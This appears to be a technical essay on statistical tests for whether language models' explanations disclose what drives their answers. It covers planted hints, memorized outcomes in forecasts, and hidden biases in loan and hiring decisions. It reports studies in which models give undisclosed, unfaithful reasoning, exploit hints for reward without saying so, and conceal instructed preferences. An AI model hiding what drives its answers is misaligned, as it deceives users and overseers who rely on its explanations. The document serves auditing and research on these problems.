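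*On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model* (Wang, Robins and Richardson, 2016) reduces each of Pearl's inequalities to a one-sided comparison of two proportions. Even with four inequalities, testing each at 2.5% keeps the overall rate of false alarms to 5%. With 100 hinted and 100 unhinted questions, the gap of 20 points would be about 3.7 standard errors from zero. This test needs far fewer questions than the Durbin-Wu-Hausman test did, mainly because the auditor varies the suspected factor directly.

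### Counting uncited switches

Researchers who plant hints usually count something very similar. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a version in which researchers ask each question with and without the hint, keep the questions where the answer switches to the hinted one, and count how often the reasoning fails to mention the hint.

If the hint in the table never drives an answer away from B, 40% of cases switch to the hinted answer. Between 20% and 30% switch without citing the hint, depending on which of the cases that would have matched it anyway start citing it. The 20 points from the inequality are the bottom of that range, so the familiar count and the formal test measure nearly the same thing.

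One advantage of the formal test is that it has a null hypothesis, so the auditor can allow for chance. Suppose a hint has no effect, and the model gives the hinted answer on a random 10% of runs whether or not the hint is there. If the auditor compares one run with the hint and one without it for each question, 9% of questions will appear to switch to the hinted answer, and none of the reasoning will cite the hint. The familiar count would label all these switches unfaithful. With the inequality, the auditor compares 10% with 10% and finds no violation.

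Zaman and Srivastava limit this problem in their basic measurement by using greedy decoding. An auditor who samples answers needs to be more careful, particularly if the hint always points to an option the model didn't choose on its first run. The first run then never matches the hint by construction, so the auditor has to run the questions again without the hint to find how often the model chooses the hinted option on its own.

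The formal test also doesn't require citing to be random. A common test for a direct effect is to control for M and see whether D still predicts Y. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, explain that this is generally invalid if something unobserved affects both M and Y. Suppose full mediation is true, and the model cites hints mainly on questions where it was more likely to give the hinted answer anyway. Without the hint, 28% of the new citers match, compared with 4% of the never-citers, for an average of 10%. With the hint, only never-citers remain among the uncited answers, so the match rate there is 4%. Controlling for M therefore makes the hint appear to lower the match rate by 6 percentage points, although it has no direct effect. The inequality still holds, as it should under full mediation,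 because matching without citing falls from 10% of all cases to 3%.

Huber and colleagues propose a test that rejects if either full mediation fails or M is not as good as random after controlling for recorded characteristics. It doesn't need monotonicity and can handle a continuous M. It suits a researcher who wants to measure how much of an effect runs through M, since that requires both conditions to hold. An auditor would find a rejection hard to interpret, because it might mean only that the model cites hints more often on some kinds of question than on others.

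### A job-search experiment

Kwon and Roth apply their test to an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimate how open other men are to women working outside the home. The experimenters told a random group of men what the others really thought. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-search service. Three to five months later, wives in the informed group were about 12 percentage points more likely to have applied for jobs.

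If the information worked only by getting wives signed up for the service, applying for a job without having signed up should have been no more common in the informed group. It was significantly more common (p = 0.02). The information affected at least 11% of couples who would not have signed up either way. Its average effect on these couples was between 11 and 18 percentage points, similar to the effect on all couples.

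Monotonicity has to be assumed here, because the information might have put some men off the service. Kwon and Roth restrict the analysis to the 284 men who had underestimated the others' openness, who are less likely to have been put off. They calculate that the lower bound stays above zero unless the information put off more than 7% of the men, or about one for every three it persuaded to sign up.

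The test can easily miss a violation as large as the one in the data. In simulated samples of 284 with a violation of that size, the procedure that Kwon and Roth recommend rejected the null 63% of the time, and Kitagawa's test 39%. The test can also give false alarms when there are few independent groups. In simulations based on an experiment with 40 groups of people, the recommended procedure rejected a true null 15% of the time instead of 5%. With 80 groups, the rate was 6%. An auditor who asks 40 questions many times each has similarly few independent groups.

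Kwon and Roth suggest at least 15 independent observations for each combination of D, M and Y. In the hint table, the model cites the hint but doesn't give the hinted answer in only 5% of hinted cases, so the auditor would need about 300 hinted questions to get 15 such cases.

### What a pass can hide

Passing the test means that full mediation could have produced the data, but it does not prove full mediation, however much data the auditor has. New citers can hide a direct effect because they leave the group that matches without citing, which offsets the affected never-citers who join it.

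Suppose that 30% of answers match the hinted answer even without the hint. With the hint, the model's reasoning cites it in two-thirds of these cases, or 20% of all cases, to support an answer the model would have given anyway. In another 15% of cases, the hint changes the answer to the hinted one, but the reasoning doesn't cite it. The share of answers that match without citing the hint therefore falls from 30% to 30 − 20 + 15 = 25%. Full mediation requires such a fall, so the test passes even though the hint changed 15% of answers without being disclosed.

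Masking can hide at most the share of cases in which the model gives the hinted answer without the hint. The auditor should therefore plant hints towards answers that the model rarely gives by itself. In the hint table, masking can hide at most 10 points.

The test is most powerful when the reasoning rarely cites the hint, even though the hint is then a weak instrument for citation. If the reasoning never cites the hint, every case is a never-citer, and any effect of the hint on the answers violates the null. If every hinted answer cites the hint, there are no never-citers and the test cannot reject the null.

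A test can also pass because the data are split too finely. Wang, Robins and Richardson tested whether living near a college is a valid instrument for the effect of education on wages. They rejected it when they controlled only for work experience. When they added race and region, the p-values rose to 1, but the 3,010 men were then split into 819 subgroups averaging fewer than four men each. They warn that such a result does not validate the instrument.

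### Errors in coding the reasoning

The accuracy of M depends on the judge that codes it, usually another language model. Suppose that full mediation is true and that, with the hint, the real figures are 40% matching and citing, 10% matching without citing, 10% citing without matching and 40% neither. Matching without citing is at 10% with or without the hint, so there is no violation. But if the judge misses half of the citations, it will record 20%, 30%, 5% and 45%, which are the figures in the hint table, so the judge's errors alone would produce the apparent violation.

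Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, derive the limit for this situation. The hint's total effect on matching is 0.40, and the recorded share of cases that match and cite is 0.20. If the judge never records a citation that isn't there, full mediation is possible only if the judge finds at most half (0.20 ÷ 0.40) of the real ones. An auditor who can show that the judge finds well over half can rule out full mediation.

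The judge may miss many citations. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own coding 80% of the time but caught only 31% of the citations. When citations are rare, a judge can miss most of them and still have high overall agreement, so the auditor should have people code a sample by hand and report the share of citations that the judge finds.

If the judge's error rates are known, the auditor can correct the table before running the test. Kwon and Roth show how to do this when the judge's errors don't depend on the answer or on whether the prompt contained the hint. Suppose the judge misses one citation in five and never invents any. The corrected share of cases that match and cite is 0.20 ÷ 0.8 = 25%, which leaves 25% that match without citing. The excess falls from 20 points to 15, and the bound falls from 27% to about 22%. Invented citations would instead make the excess look too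 small and could hide a real violation.

Some disagreements are about what counts as citing. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three automatic judges on the same 10,276 answers that open models had switched to match a hint. The judges classified 74%, 83% and 70% of the answers as acknowledging the hint. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, one judge put the share at 97% and another at 54%, so the uncited share was 3% or 46% depending on the judge.

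Young traces this to answers that mention a professor's suggestion and then say that careful analysis led to the same conclusion. One judge counted the mention as disclosure, while the other required the answer to give the hint as a reason. Young considers both readings defensible. They correspond to different null hypotheses, and an auditor should report the result for each. A rejection is more damaging under the lenient reading, because it means the hint changed answers whose reasoning never mentioned it.

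### Finer codes and weaker assumptions

M can take more than two values. Extra values add little for a planted hint, because any mention of the hint must be new. They are more useful when the reasoning could cite something that appears in both versions of the prompt. For example, an auditor might add a sentence about religion to a random half of the loan files and code each explanation as relying on debt not at all, somewhat or decisively.

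Kwon and Roth's general rule is that, for each level of M, the share of cases with that level and a particular answer cannot rise by more than the share of cases that moved into the level. The auditor cannot observe which cases moved. If "decisively" gains 20 points, "not at all" loses 20 and "somewhat" stays at 40%, then 20% of the files may have moved from the bottom to the top, or 20% may have moved from the bottom to the middle while another 20% moved from the middle to the top. The test assumes the pattern most favorable to full mediation, so approvals coded "somewhat" could rise by up to 20% of all files without a violation. Kwon and Roth's R package, TestMechs, does these calculations.

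Monotonicity is less certain for loans than for hints. In the earlier example, an edit made the explanation stop citing debt in 10 files out of 100. Approvals without a citation could then rise by 10 points even under full mediation. The auditor can allow for this by setting a limit on how many cases move the wrong way and subtracting that limit from the excess. Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, derives conditions that help distinguish a failure of monotonicity from a failure of exclusion.

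Pearl reports a proof, however, that any data are compatible with a valid instrument if M is continuous and D takes separate values, such as hint or no hint. The input might shift M slightly in every case, leaving no cases with an unchanged M to check. The leak in the numerical model was undetectable because the stated reason there was a continuous score.

Grouping the scores into a few bins makes a test possible again, but requires assuming that changes within a bin don't affect the answer. Kwon and Roth call this a strong assumption if taken literally. An auditor can relax it by allowing such changes to affect a small share of cases and rejecting only if the bound exceeds that share.

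### What a rejection means

A rejection shows that citing the hint is not the only route from the hint to the answer. It does not show that the effect bypassed the reasoning text. The hint might lead the model to recall and write down facts that favour B, and those facts might then determine the answer. M would be 0 throughout, even though the reasoning had carried the effect. Zaman and Srivastava find evidence that uncited hints sometimes work this way. A reader of the reasoning would still not know that the hint had influenced the answer, so the rejection matters for an audit of disclosure in either case.

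An auditor can learn more about how the information affects the answer by coding several features of the text and testing them together. Kwon and Roth test two possible mechanisms, separately and together, using an experiment in Pakistan in which therapy for mothers with depression improved their control over money seven years later. They reject the hypothesis that the whole effect came from having a grandmother in the home (p = 0.02), or from a better relationship with the husband (p = 0.03). They cannot reject that the two together explain it (p = 0.65), though they still estimate that the therapy affected at least 7% of the women for whom neither had changed.

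The equivalent for a hint would be to code whether the reasoning cites the hint and whether it argues for B. But a model that argues for B will nearly always answer B, so the answer would rarely change without a change in the codes. The test would then pass almost regardless of how the hint worked.

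## Testing whether a forecast draws on memorized outcomes

A researcher can remove a planted hint from the prompt, but not an outcome the model memorized in training. If the training text described how a company's shares moved in July 2020, the researcher cannot tell whether the model inferred a correct forecast for that month from the news in the prompt or recalled the outcome. Economists call this problem lookahead bias.

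Telling a model to ignore later events may not stop it from reproducing memorized text. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tested this instruction on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of US Congress bills and asked for the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word without the instruction, and 330 when they told it to use nothing from after the bill's introduction. With 10,000 financial headlines, the instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

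These completions show that the text was in the training data, but not that the model remembered what happened to the bills. GPT-4o's predictions of whether a bill would pass the House were 91.2% accurate, but only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been 92.6% accurate. A study by Sarkar and Vafa, which Ludwig and colleagues also discuss, gives stronger evidence of remembered outcomes. When Meta's Llama 2 was asked to predict companies' risks from their earnings calls of September to November 2019, it mentioned Covid-19 in over a quarter of cases.

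### A forecast correlated with the surprise

In the loan audit, the outcome was the model's own answer. Here the model's answer is a forecast, and the outcome is what happened in the world:

outcome = predictable part + surprise

An outcome has a predictable part, which is the best forecast anyone could make from the information available at the time, and a surprise, which that information could not have predicted. A forecast that uses only that information is uncorrelated with the surprise, while one that draws on a memorized outcome is correlated with it. This correlation is endogeneity, the condition the Durbin-Wu-Hausman test is designed to detect, but here the researcher knows which hidden factor to suspect. It is difficult to test for because the data contain only the outcome, not its two parts.

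Ludwig and colleagues approach the problem through the researcher's sample. A model's accuracy on past data is a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere only if there is "no training leakage", which they define as

average of [P(t | sampled) ÷ P(t) − 1] × loss = 0

Here *t* records whether a text was in the training data, P(t) is the probability that it was, and P(t | sampled) is the same probability for a text that the researcher sampled. The loss is the size of the model's error on that text. Sampled texts should be no more or less likely than texts in general to have been in the training data, or any difference should at least be unrelated to the model's errors.

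Suppose a model gets 10% of the headlines that were in its training data wrong, and 45% of the others. If 90% of the researcher's headlines were in the training data, the measured error rate is 13.5%. On tomorrow's headlines, it will be 45%. Ludwig and colleagues interpret this gap as omitted variable bias, where the omitted variable is what the training data contained.

The safest way to meet the condition is to use a model with published weights and test it only on documents that appeared after the weights were published. Confidential documents that never reached the public internet also work. Another option is to sample randomly from a known collection, such as all economics papers from 2000 to 2020, because random selection does not depend on which papers were in the training data. But random sampling would not help an auditor detect recall. If the model had memorized every paper's citation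 count, the sample would still correctly estimate its accuracy on that collection, so the condition would hold even though every forecast was recalled.

### Asking the model what it remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, try to measure the memory itself. Their revised version of June 2026 tests Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023. For stock returns, the procedure has four steps:

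1. Show the model a headline about a company and ask whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the share price. Code the answer as 1, 0 or −1. This is the forecast.
2. In a separate prompt, give only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the next trading day. Ask whether the share price went up or down that day, and tell the model to answer "unknown" if it does not recall.
3. Read off the probabilities that the model assigns to "up" and "down", and add them. The sum is the lookahead propensity. It is near 1 if the model commits to a direction and near 0 if it answers "unknown".
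4. Regress the actual return on the forecast, the propensity and their product.

On 28 July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. When the recall query gave the model only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999.

The regression in the fourth step is

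return = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × propensity + b₃ × (forecast × propensity) + error

The regression also includes a separate average for each company and each date. The interaction coefficient b₃ measures how much better the forecast works on dates the model seems to have memorized. Under the null hypothesis that no memorized content reaches the forecast, b₃ is zero. The test is one-sided, so b₃ counts as evidence of lookahead bias at the 5% level only if it is at least about 1.64 standard errors above zero.

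The propensity measures whether the model commits to an answer, even a wrong one, so Gao and colleagues check whether the recalled direction, the probability of "up" minus that of "down", predicts the actual return. In the half of company-days with the higher propensity, moving from 0 to 1 on this measure is associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. The other half shows no detectable relationship. So the model remembers something, but probably not much. If it remembered every direction correctly, this difference would be roughly the average size of a daily move, which was above 0.8 percentage points in these data. Much of what the propensity picks up may be confident guessing.

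### Stock returns and capital spending

Gao and colleagues also apply the test to capital expenditure, which is company spending on things like buildings and equipment. The model reads the first 1,000 words of an earnings call and forecasts whether spending will rise or fall, on a five-point scale from −1 to 1. The outcome is spending two quarters later as a percentage of the company's assets, and the recall query is about that same quarter. The table shows the results for both applications, with t-statistics in parentheses.

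| | Returns, 2012–2023 | Returns, 2024 | Spending, calls of 2006–2020 | Spending, calls of 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 91,357 | 7,568 | 106,994 | 6,744 |
| Average propensity | 0.414 | 0.000007 | 0.028 | 0.0000002 |
| Forecast, without interaction | 0.209 (12.18) | 0.436 (6.47) | 0.547 (16.69) | 0.230 (3.44) |
| Interaction | 0.162 (3.64) | 10,172 (1.06) | 0.512 (2.01) | 276,110 (1.35) |

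In the years the training data covers, the interaction is positive and significant for both outcomes. A headline that is one step better is associated with a next-day return 0.141 points higher when the propensity is 0, and 0.303 points higher when it is 1.

Gao and colleagues do not estimate how much of the forecast comes from memory, but we can make a rough upper guess from their numbers. If the whole interaction were due to memory, it would account for 0.162 × 0.414 = 0.067 points of the forecast's average effect on returns, or about a third. For capital spending, the same calculation gives 0.512 × 0.028 = 0.014 points, or less than 3% of the average effect. The capital spending result depends on very few cases, since only 2.1% of the company-quarters have a propensity above one half.

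After the cutoff, the propensity falls almost to zero. None of the thousands of recall queries about 2024 produced a propensity above 0.0001, which is good evidence that the measure depends on the training data. The interaction is also no longer significant, which Gao and colleagues take as confirmation that memory caused it.

### Other reasons the forecast might work better

The lookahead propensity is a moderator, not an instrument. A moderator marks the cases where the relationship between two variables is stronger, which can happen for many reasons.

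The most likely alternative explanation is news coverage. A model memorizes dates that got heavy press coverage, and big news gets more of it. The average propensity for stock returns peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made markets swing. Suppose a good headline raises the next day's return by 0.14 points on quiet days and 0.30 points on heavily covered days because the news is bigger. If the propensity is near 0 on the quiet days and near 1 on the others, the interaction is about 0.16, almost exactly the published estimate, even though the forecast uses no memorized outcomes.

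A forecast in percentage points would avoid this problem, since bigger news would also produce a bigger forecast. But the headline forecast can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the coefficient also reflects the size of the news. The separate averages for each date remove the average return on a day but not differences in how strongly shares react to news, so they don't solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues allow for the model's confidence in its reading of the headline, the interaction hardly changes. But that confidence averages 0.986, and a model can assign equal confidence to its readings of a small piece of good news and a large one.

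The post-cutoff comparison also cannot show whether memory or coverage caused the interaction. The propensity is near zero everywhere, so the regression has almost no variation from which to estimate an interaction. For stock returns in 2024, the standard error is about 9,600, and the 95% confidence interval of roughly −8,600 to 29,000 includes the earlier estimate of 0.162 and practically any other value. The interaction would have lost its significance under either explanation.

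An auditor could learn more by replacing the propensity in the post-cutoff data with a measure that still varies, such as the number of articles about the company or its average propensity in earlier years. If the forecast still works better for heavily covered companies in 2024, when the model cannot have memorized the outcomes, coverage explains at least part of the original result.

Two other post-cutoff results suggest caution. The headline forecast was about twice as strong in 2024 as in the earlier years. One year may not be typical, but the strength of the forecast clearly varies a lot for reasons other than memory. The recalled direction also still predicted capital spending after the cutoff (t = 2.98), which can't be due to memorized outcomes because the model had no training text about those quarters. This regression compares companies within an industry instead of comparing each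 company with itself, so the tiny differences in probability may reflect which companies usually spend heavily.

### When more memory produces a smaller slope

The test can also miss serious contamination. In the model that Gao and colleagues use, a contaminated forecast is the predictable part plus *a* times the surprise. The contamination strength *a* is the propensity multiplied by the model's general tendency to use what it remembers. If *v* is the variance of the predictable part and *w* the variance of the surprise, the covariance of forecast and outcome is v + aw and the variance of the forecast is v + a²w. A regression of the outcome on the forecast therefore has the slope

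(v + aw) ÷ (v + a²w)

The slope is 1 for an uncontaminated forecast and also when *a* is 1, because the forecast then equals the outcome. It is higher when *a* is between 0 and 1. With slight contamination, the forecast moves by only a small fraction of the surprise while the outcome moves by all of it, so each unit of change in the forecast goes with several units of change in the outcome.

The table shows the slope when *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 1. These values are not extreme for share prices, which are hard to predict. In Gao and colleagues' data, the headline forecast accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance in next-day returns. The last column assumes that both parts are normally distributed and that the researcher keeps only the direction of the forecast, coded as 1 or −1.

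| Contamination strength *a* | Slope, numerical forecast | Slope, direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 4.80 | 0.43 |
| 0.09 | 5.52 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 4.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.96 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

For a numerical forecast, the slope peaks when the contamination strength *a* is near 0.09 and then falls. If *a* ranges from 0.09 to 0.9 in a sample, the slope drops from 5.5 to 1.1 as the propensity rises. The interaction is then negative, so the one-sided test fails to detect that the forecast is badly contaminated.

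Gao and colleagues' proof assumes that the slope never falls as the propensity increases. They recognize that this may not hold, and suggest checking it by sorting the observations into bins by propensity and estimating the slope in each. They also suggest replacing the propensity with bins or ranks in the main regression. Their tables do not report slopes by bin, but the check is easy to run, and a slope that rises and then falls would be a warning sign. The check would not distinguish memory from coverage, since both can make the slope rise.

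Keeping only the direction removes the hump, as the last column shows, so the published stock result is less exposed to this problem than a numerical forecast would be. But it also introduces the coverage problem, because a direction doesn't include the size of the news. An auditor with numerical forecasts could run the test once with the numbers and once with only their directions.

### Changing only the date

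*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) looks for the effect of memory on the forecast rather than measuring memory itself. One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, the US central bank's interest rate as 3.0%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%. The model's instructions are to forecast the interest rate a year ahead, using no knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures. A second prompt has the same figures and instructions but gives the date as 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instructions has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should not differ.

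The researchers ran this comparison for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. They tested three open models from Chinese companies (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1). For each date, they drew 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. They compared the two sets using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. To see how large a gap chance would produce, they shuffled the forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times.

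Their second test moves the knowledge cutoff forward to the forecast date, so the first prompt would allow knowledge up to May 2005. Forecasts can then differ even if the model has not memorized the outcome, because it may know a good deal about the economy of early 2005 that the prompt leaves out and has no such background for 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. A backtest would still be misleading, because the model will lack that background when it forecasts the real future.

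None of the three models passed either test. In one printed answer, Kimi-K2 forecast a rate of 5.0%, which matches the actual rate in May 2006. The explanation bases this figure on how fast the central bank raised rates in the 1990s and includes a statement that only information up to May 2002 was used. One answer proves little, since steady quarter-point increases would also have led to 5.0%. But a reader could not tell from the explanation whether the forecast drew on a memorized outcome.

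The fake date tests need no token probabilities or data on outcomes, and they can examine one date at a time. Their main weakness is the assumption that a model not using memorized outcomes would give the same forecast whatever the date. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that a model could associate certain years with science fiction, or treat odd and even years differently. The fake date is always in February, while most of the real ones are not, so seasonal patterns could also affect the forecasts. They checked the assumption by moving the knowledge cutoff to August 2025 and varying the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts were mostly but not perfectly stable.

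A model could pass this test and still have lookahead bias, because later knowledge could affect both forecasts equally. A failure shows only that changing the date changes the forecast. An auditor could test for lookahead bias more directly by also checking whether forecasts with the real date are more accurate than those with the fake one. Odd reactions to the year 2030 would not necessarily make the real-date forecasts more accurate, but background knowledge of the period still could.

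### Models that stop at a date

The most direct comparison is with a model that cannot have seen the outcome. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve small models (1.3 billion parameters each) from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected by the end of that year. To confirm the cutoffs, they tested the models on news headlines from different years and found that headlines newer than a model's training data were harder for it to predict.

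The models then rated 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral. For the leak-free forecasts, each year's headlines went to the model whose training data ended the year before. For the leaky forecasts, the 2024 model rated all the headlines. A one-standard-deviation increase in the leak-free forecast was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). For the leaky forecast, the difference was 33.0 basis points, about a sixth larger.

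Yan and colleagues emphasize a larger number, which they get by regressing returns on the leak-free forecast and on the difference between the leaky and leak-free forecasts. A one-standard-deviation increase in that difference is associated with a 26.4-basis-point higher return (t = 10.65). They call this the lookahead premium.

A positive coefficient on the difference between two models' ratings does not prove leakage, because a second model would normally improve the forecast even if it had no leakage. Suppose two models that have memorized no outcomes rate the same headlines, each with independent errors as variable as the true signal. The best prediction of returns gives each rating a weight of one-third, which averages out some of the errors. This is equivalent to a prediction from the first rating and the difference (the second rating minus the first), in which the difference has a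 coefficient of one-third. A fairer benchmark would be how much a second leak-free model adds, such as one whose training data ended a year earlier.

The comparison between 28.3 and 33.0 does not have this flaw, and a larger family of date-limited models, PIT-4B, shows a similar rise from 29.6 to 32.7. A third family, ChronoGPT, shows no clear premium, but its forecasts are weak to begin with. Newer web pages might also make better training data, though Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because all their models trained on about the same amount of text. The bigger limitation for an auditor is that these results come from small research models. A large commercial model has probably memorized more, and nobody can retrain it with an earlier cutoff date.

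### Telling the model what its score is for

Memory can also affect answers that are not forecasts. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to rate the business sentiment in earnings calls of large US companies from −1 to 1. In one version of the prompt, they added a sentence saying that the score would later help predict the company's stock return. The call and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

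They then calculated the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and betting against the fifth with the lowest. Before October 2023, when the model's training data ends, this strategy returned 1.55% a month using scores from the prompt with the extra sentence and 1.07% using scores from the prompt without it. Afterwards the returns were almost the same, at 2.27% and 2.24%. If the extra sentence had made the model read the calls more carefully, the advantage should have continued.

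This post-cutoff comparison is much more informative than the one for lookahead propensity, because the researchers can add the sentence in any period. In a regression of returns on the scores, the sentence added 0.68 in predictive power before the cutoff and zero after it, with a 95% interval of about ±0.27. The evidence covers only 36 months, and the difference between the periods is barely significant (p = 0.046). Cao and colleagues report similar results with Google's Gemini 2.5.

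An earlier exchange about whether sentiment scores predict stock returns had about the same effect as the added sentence, so the purpose does not have to be explicit. Asking the model to audit its own score for hindsight reduced the effect by about 45%. People can also label a small sample by hand for a score like this, though not for a forecast. Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, use such labels to correct the later regression for the model's errors, including lookahead bias. The labellers would also have to be people who don't remember what happened.

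Cao and colleagues also looked at the reasoning of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, when it scored First Republic Bank for April 2023. The bank failed on 1 May. With the added sentence, the model gave −0.55, and its reasoning mentioned "their failure on May 1, 2023". Without it, the model gave 0.3 and discussed only the call. In the first case the reasoning disclosed the memorized outcome as grounds for the low score, but a user who saw only the score would not have known this. None of the statistical tests for lookahead bias distinguishes disclosed from undisclosed use, so an auditor who wants to show undisclosed use also has to code the explanations for whether they mention the outcome.

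## Changing a factor and checking whether the explanation mentions it

When the suspected factor is in the prompt, such as an applicant's religion in a loan file, an auditor can use a simpler test, called counterfactual prompting:

1. Write two versions of each file that differ only in the suspected factor.
2. Run the model on both versions and compare the answers.
3. Where the answer flips, check whether the explanations cite the factor as a reason.

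The auditor sets the factor in this test, so it can't be correlated with anything unrecorded, and no instrument is needed. In the numerical model, the hidden factor *u* adds 0.5 to the score directly and another 0.6 by changing the stated reason, so raising *u* by one unit raises the average score by 1.1. The test needs no first stage or exclusion restriction, because it checks whether the factor changes the answer by any route. Running every file in both versions also makes the comparison more precise.

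*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned in training to exploit such hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

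### Searching for factors automatically

The researchers in both of those studies chose the cues themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues, who found the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, automated this step. They sorted the files into ten groups of similar texts and showed three from each group to OpenAI's o3 model, which proposed attributes that might sway a biased decision-maker. o3 did not see the audited models' answers, so it could not fit its proposals to the results.

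For each attribute, o3 also wrote one instruction for making it more prominent, another for making it less prominent, and a guide to what counts as a mention. A smaller model then used the instructions to write the paired files. For the loan task, o3 proposed 256 attributes, and 152 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty edits. They also dropped any attribute that a model cited in more than 30% of its explanations of the unedited files, since it was not hidden. That left 84 to test on Claude.

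The search starts with 200 files and adds more at each stage. It tests each attribute with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the decision flipped. If the attribute has no effect, chance flips should go in either direction equally often. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Like H, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when there is no real difference. For religion, the roughly 350 flips split into about 221 and 129, so the statistic is (221 − 129)² ÷ 350, or about 24.

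If none of the 84 attributes had any effect, about four would still pass at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of attributes tested, so each has to pass at about 0.06%. This raises the threshold for the test statistic from 3.84 to about 11.8, which religion still passes easily.

Checking the results after every stage also makes false positives more likely. The researchers therefore use the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which sets a much higher threshold at the early stages. After a quarter of the files, the statistic has to reach about 47, four times the threshold at the end. The search also drops an attribute if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping early in these two ways cut the cost of the whole study by about a third, to roughly $5,000.

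### A weakness of the 30% threshold

The 30% limit on citations applies to all the flips, including chance ones, where an honest explanation would not cite the attribute.

Suppose religion only ever helped minority applicants. Chance then produced about 129 flips in each direction, and religion produced the other 92. A model that cited religion in exactly those 92 cases would have cited it in 26% of the 350 flips. The search would class religion as unverbalized even though the model had disclosed it every time it mattered.

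The actual rate of 12.4% corresponds to about 43 flips. Even if all of them were among the 92, the model failed to cite religion in more than half of the cases where religion changed the decision. The finding therefore holds, but the true disclosure rate could be as high as 47%. An auditor can reduce this problem by running each version several times and keeping only the pairs where the decision differs consistently.

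### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models from 2025, which screened 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They reported 52 unverbalized influences, with effects that ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Some of these overlap because o3 often generated several versions of the same attribute. The table shows six of the influences.

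| Attribute favoured | Model and task | Effect (points) | Cited in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Spanish-language ability | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Error-free English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |

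In one pair from the first row, a janitor reports an income of $156,564. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the loan. When the file described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan.

Every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

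The explanations usually disclosed the largest effects. Living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points, and the explanations cited location whenever it changed the decision. Good English raised the chance of an interview by 21.5 points, and the explanations usually cited that too. Good English had a smaller effect on loan decisions, and the explanations there did not mention it.

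Only 35 of the 52 effects have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which looks odd given the strict test they all passed. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti-Caffo method, which treats the paired versions as independent groups. For religion, their interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while one that accounts for the pairing would run from about 2.2 to 5.2.

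They also describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, because the strict thresholds discard borderline results. The thresholds probably made them miss some influences, but that doesn't mean the reported effects are too small. Strict thresholds tend to select estimates that chance has pushed upwards, so the true effects may well be smaller.

To check whether the search could find hidden influences, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 tests they told it to conceal the preference, and in another 40 to state it openly. The search found 34 of the concealed preferences and correctly excluded all the open ones. This is encouraging, but the planted preferences were probably much easier to detect than a natural effect of 3 points, because the instructions told the model to always approve one group and reject the other.

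### How much depends on the judge

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, classified each explanation by whether it cited the attribute. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand to check its accuracy. Its labels matched theirs on 84, and its errors were more often false positives, where it marked a citation and they didn't, which makes the list of hidden influences more conservative.

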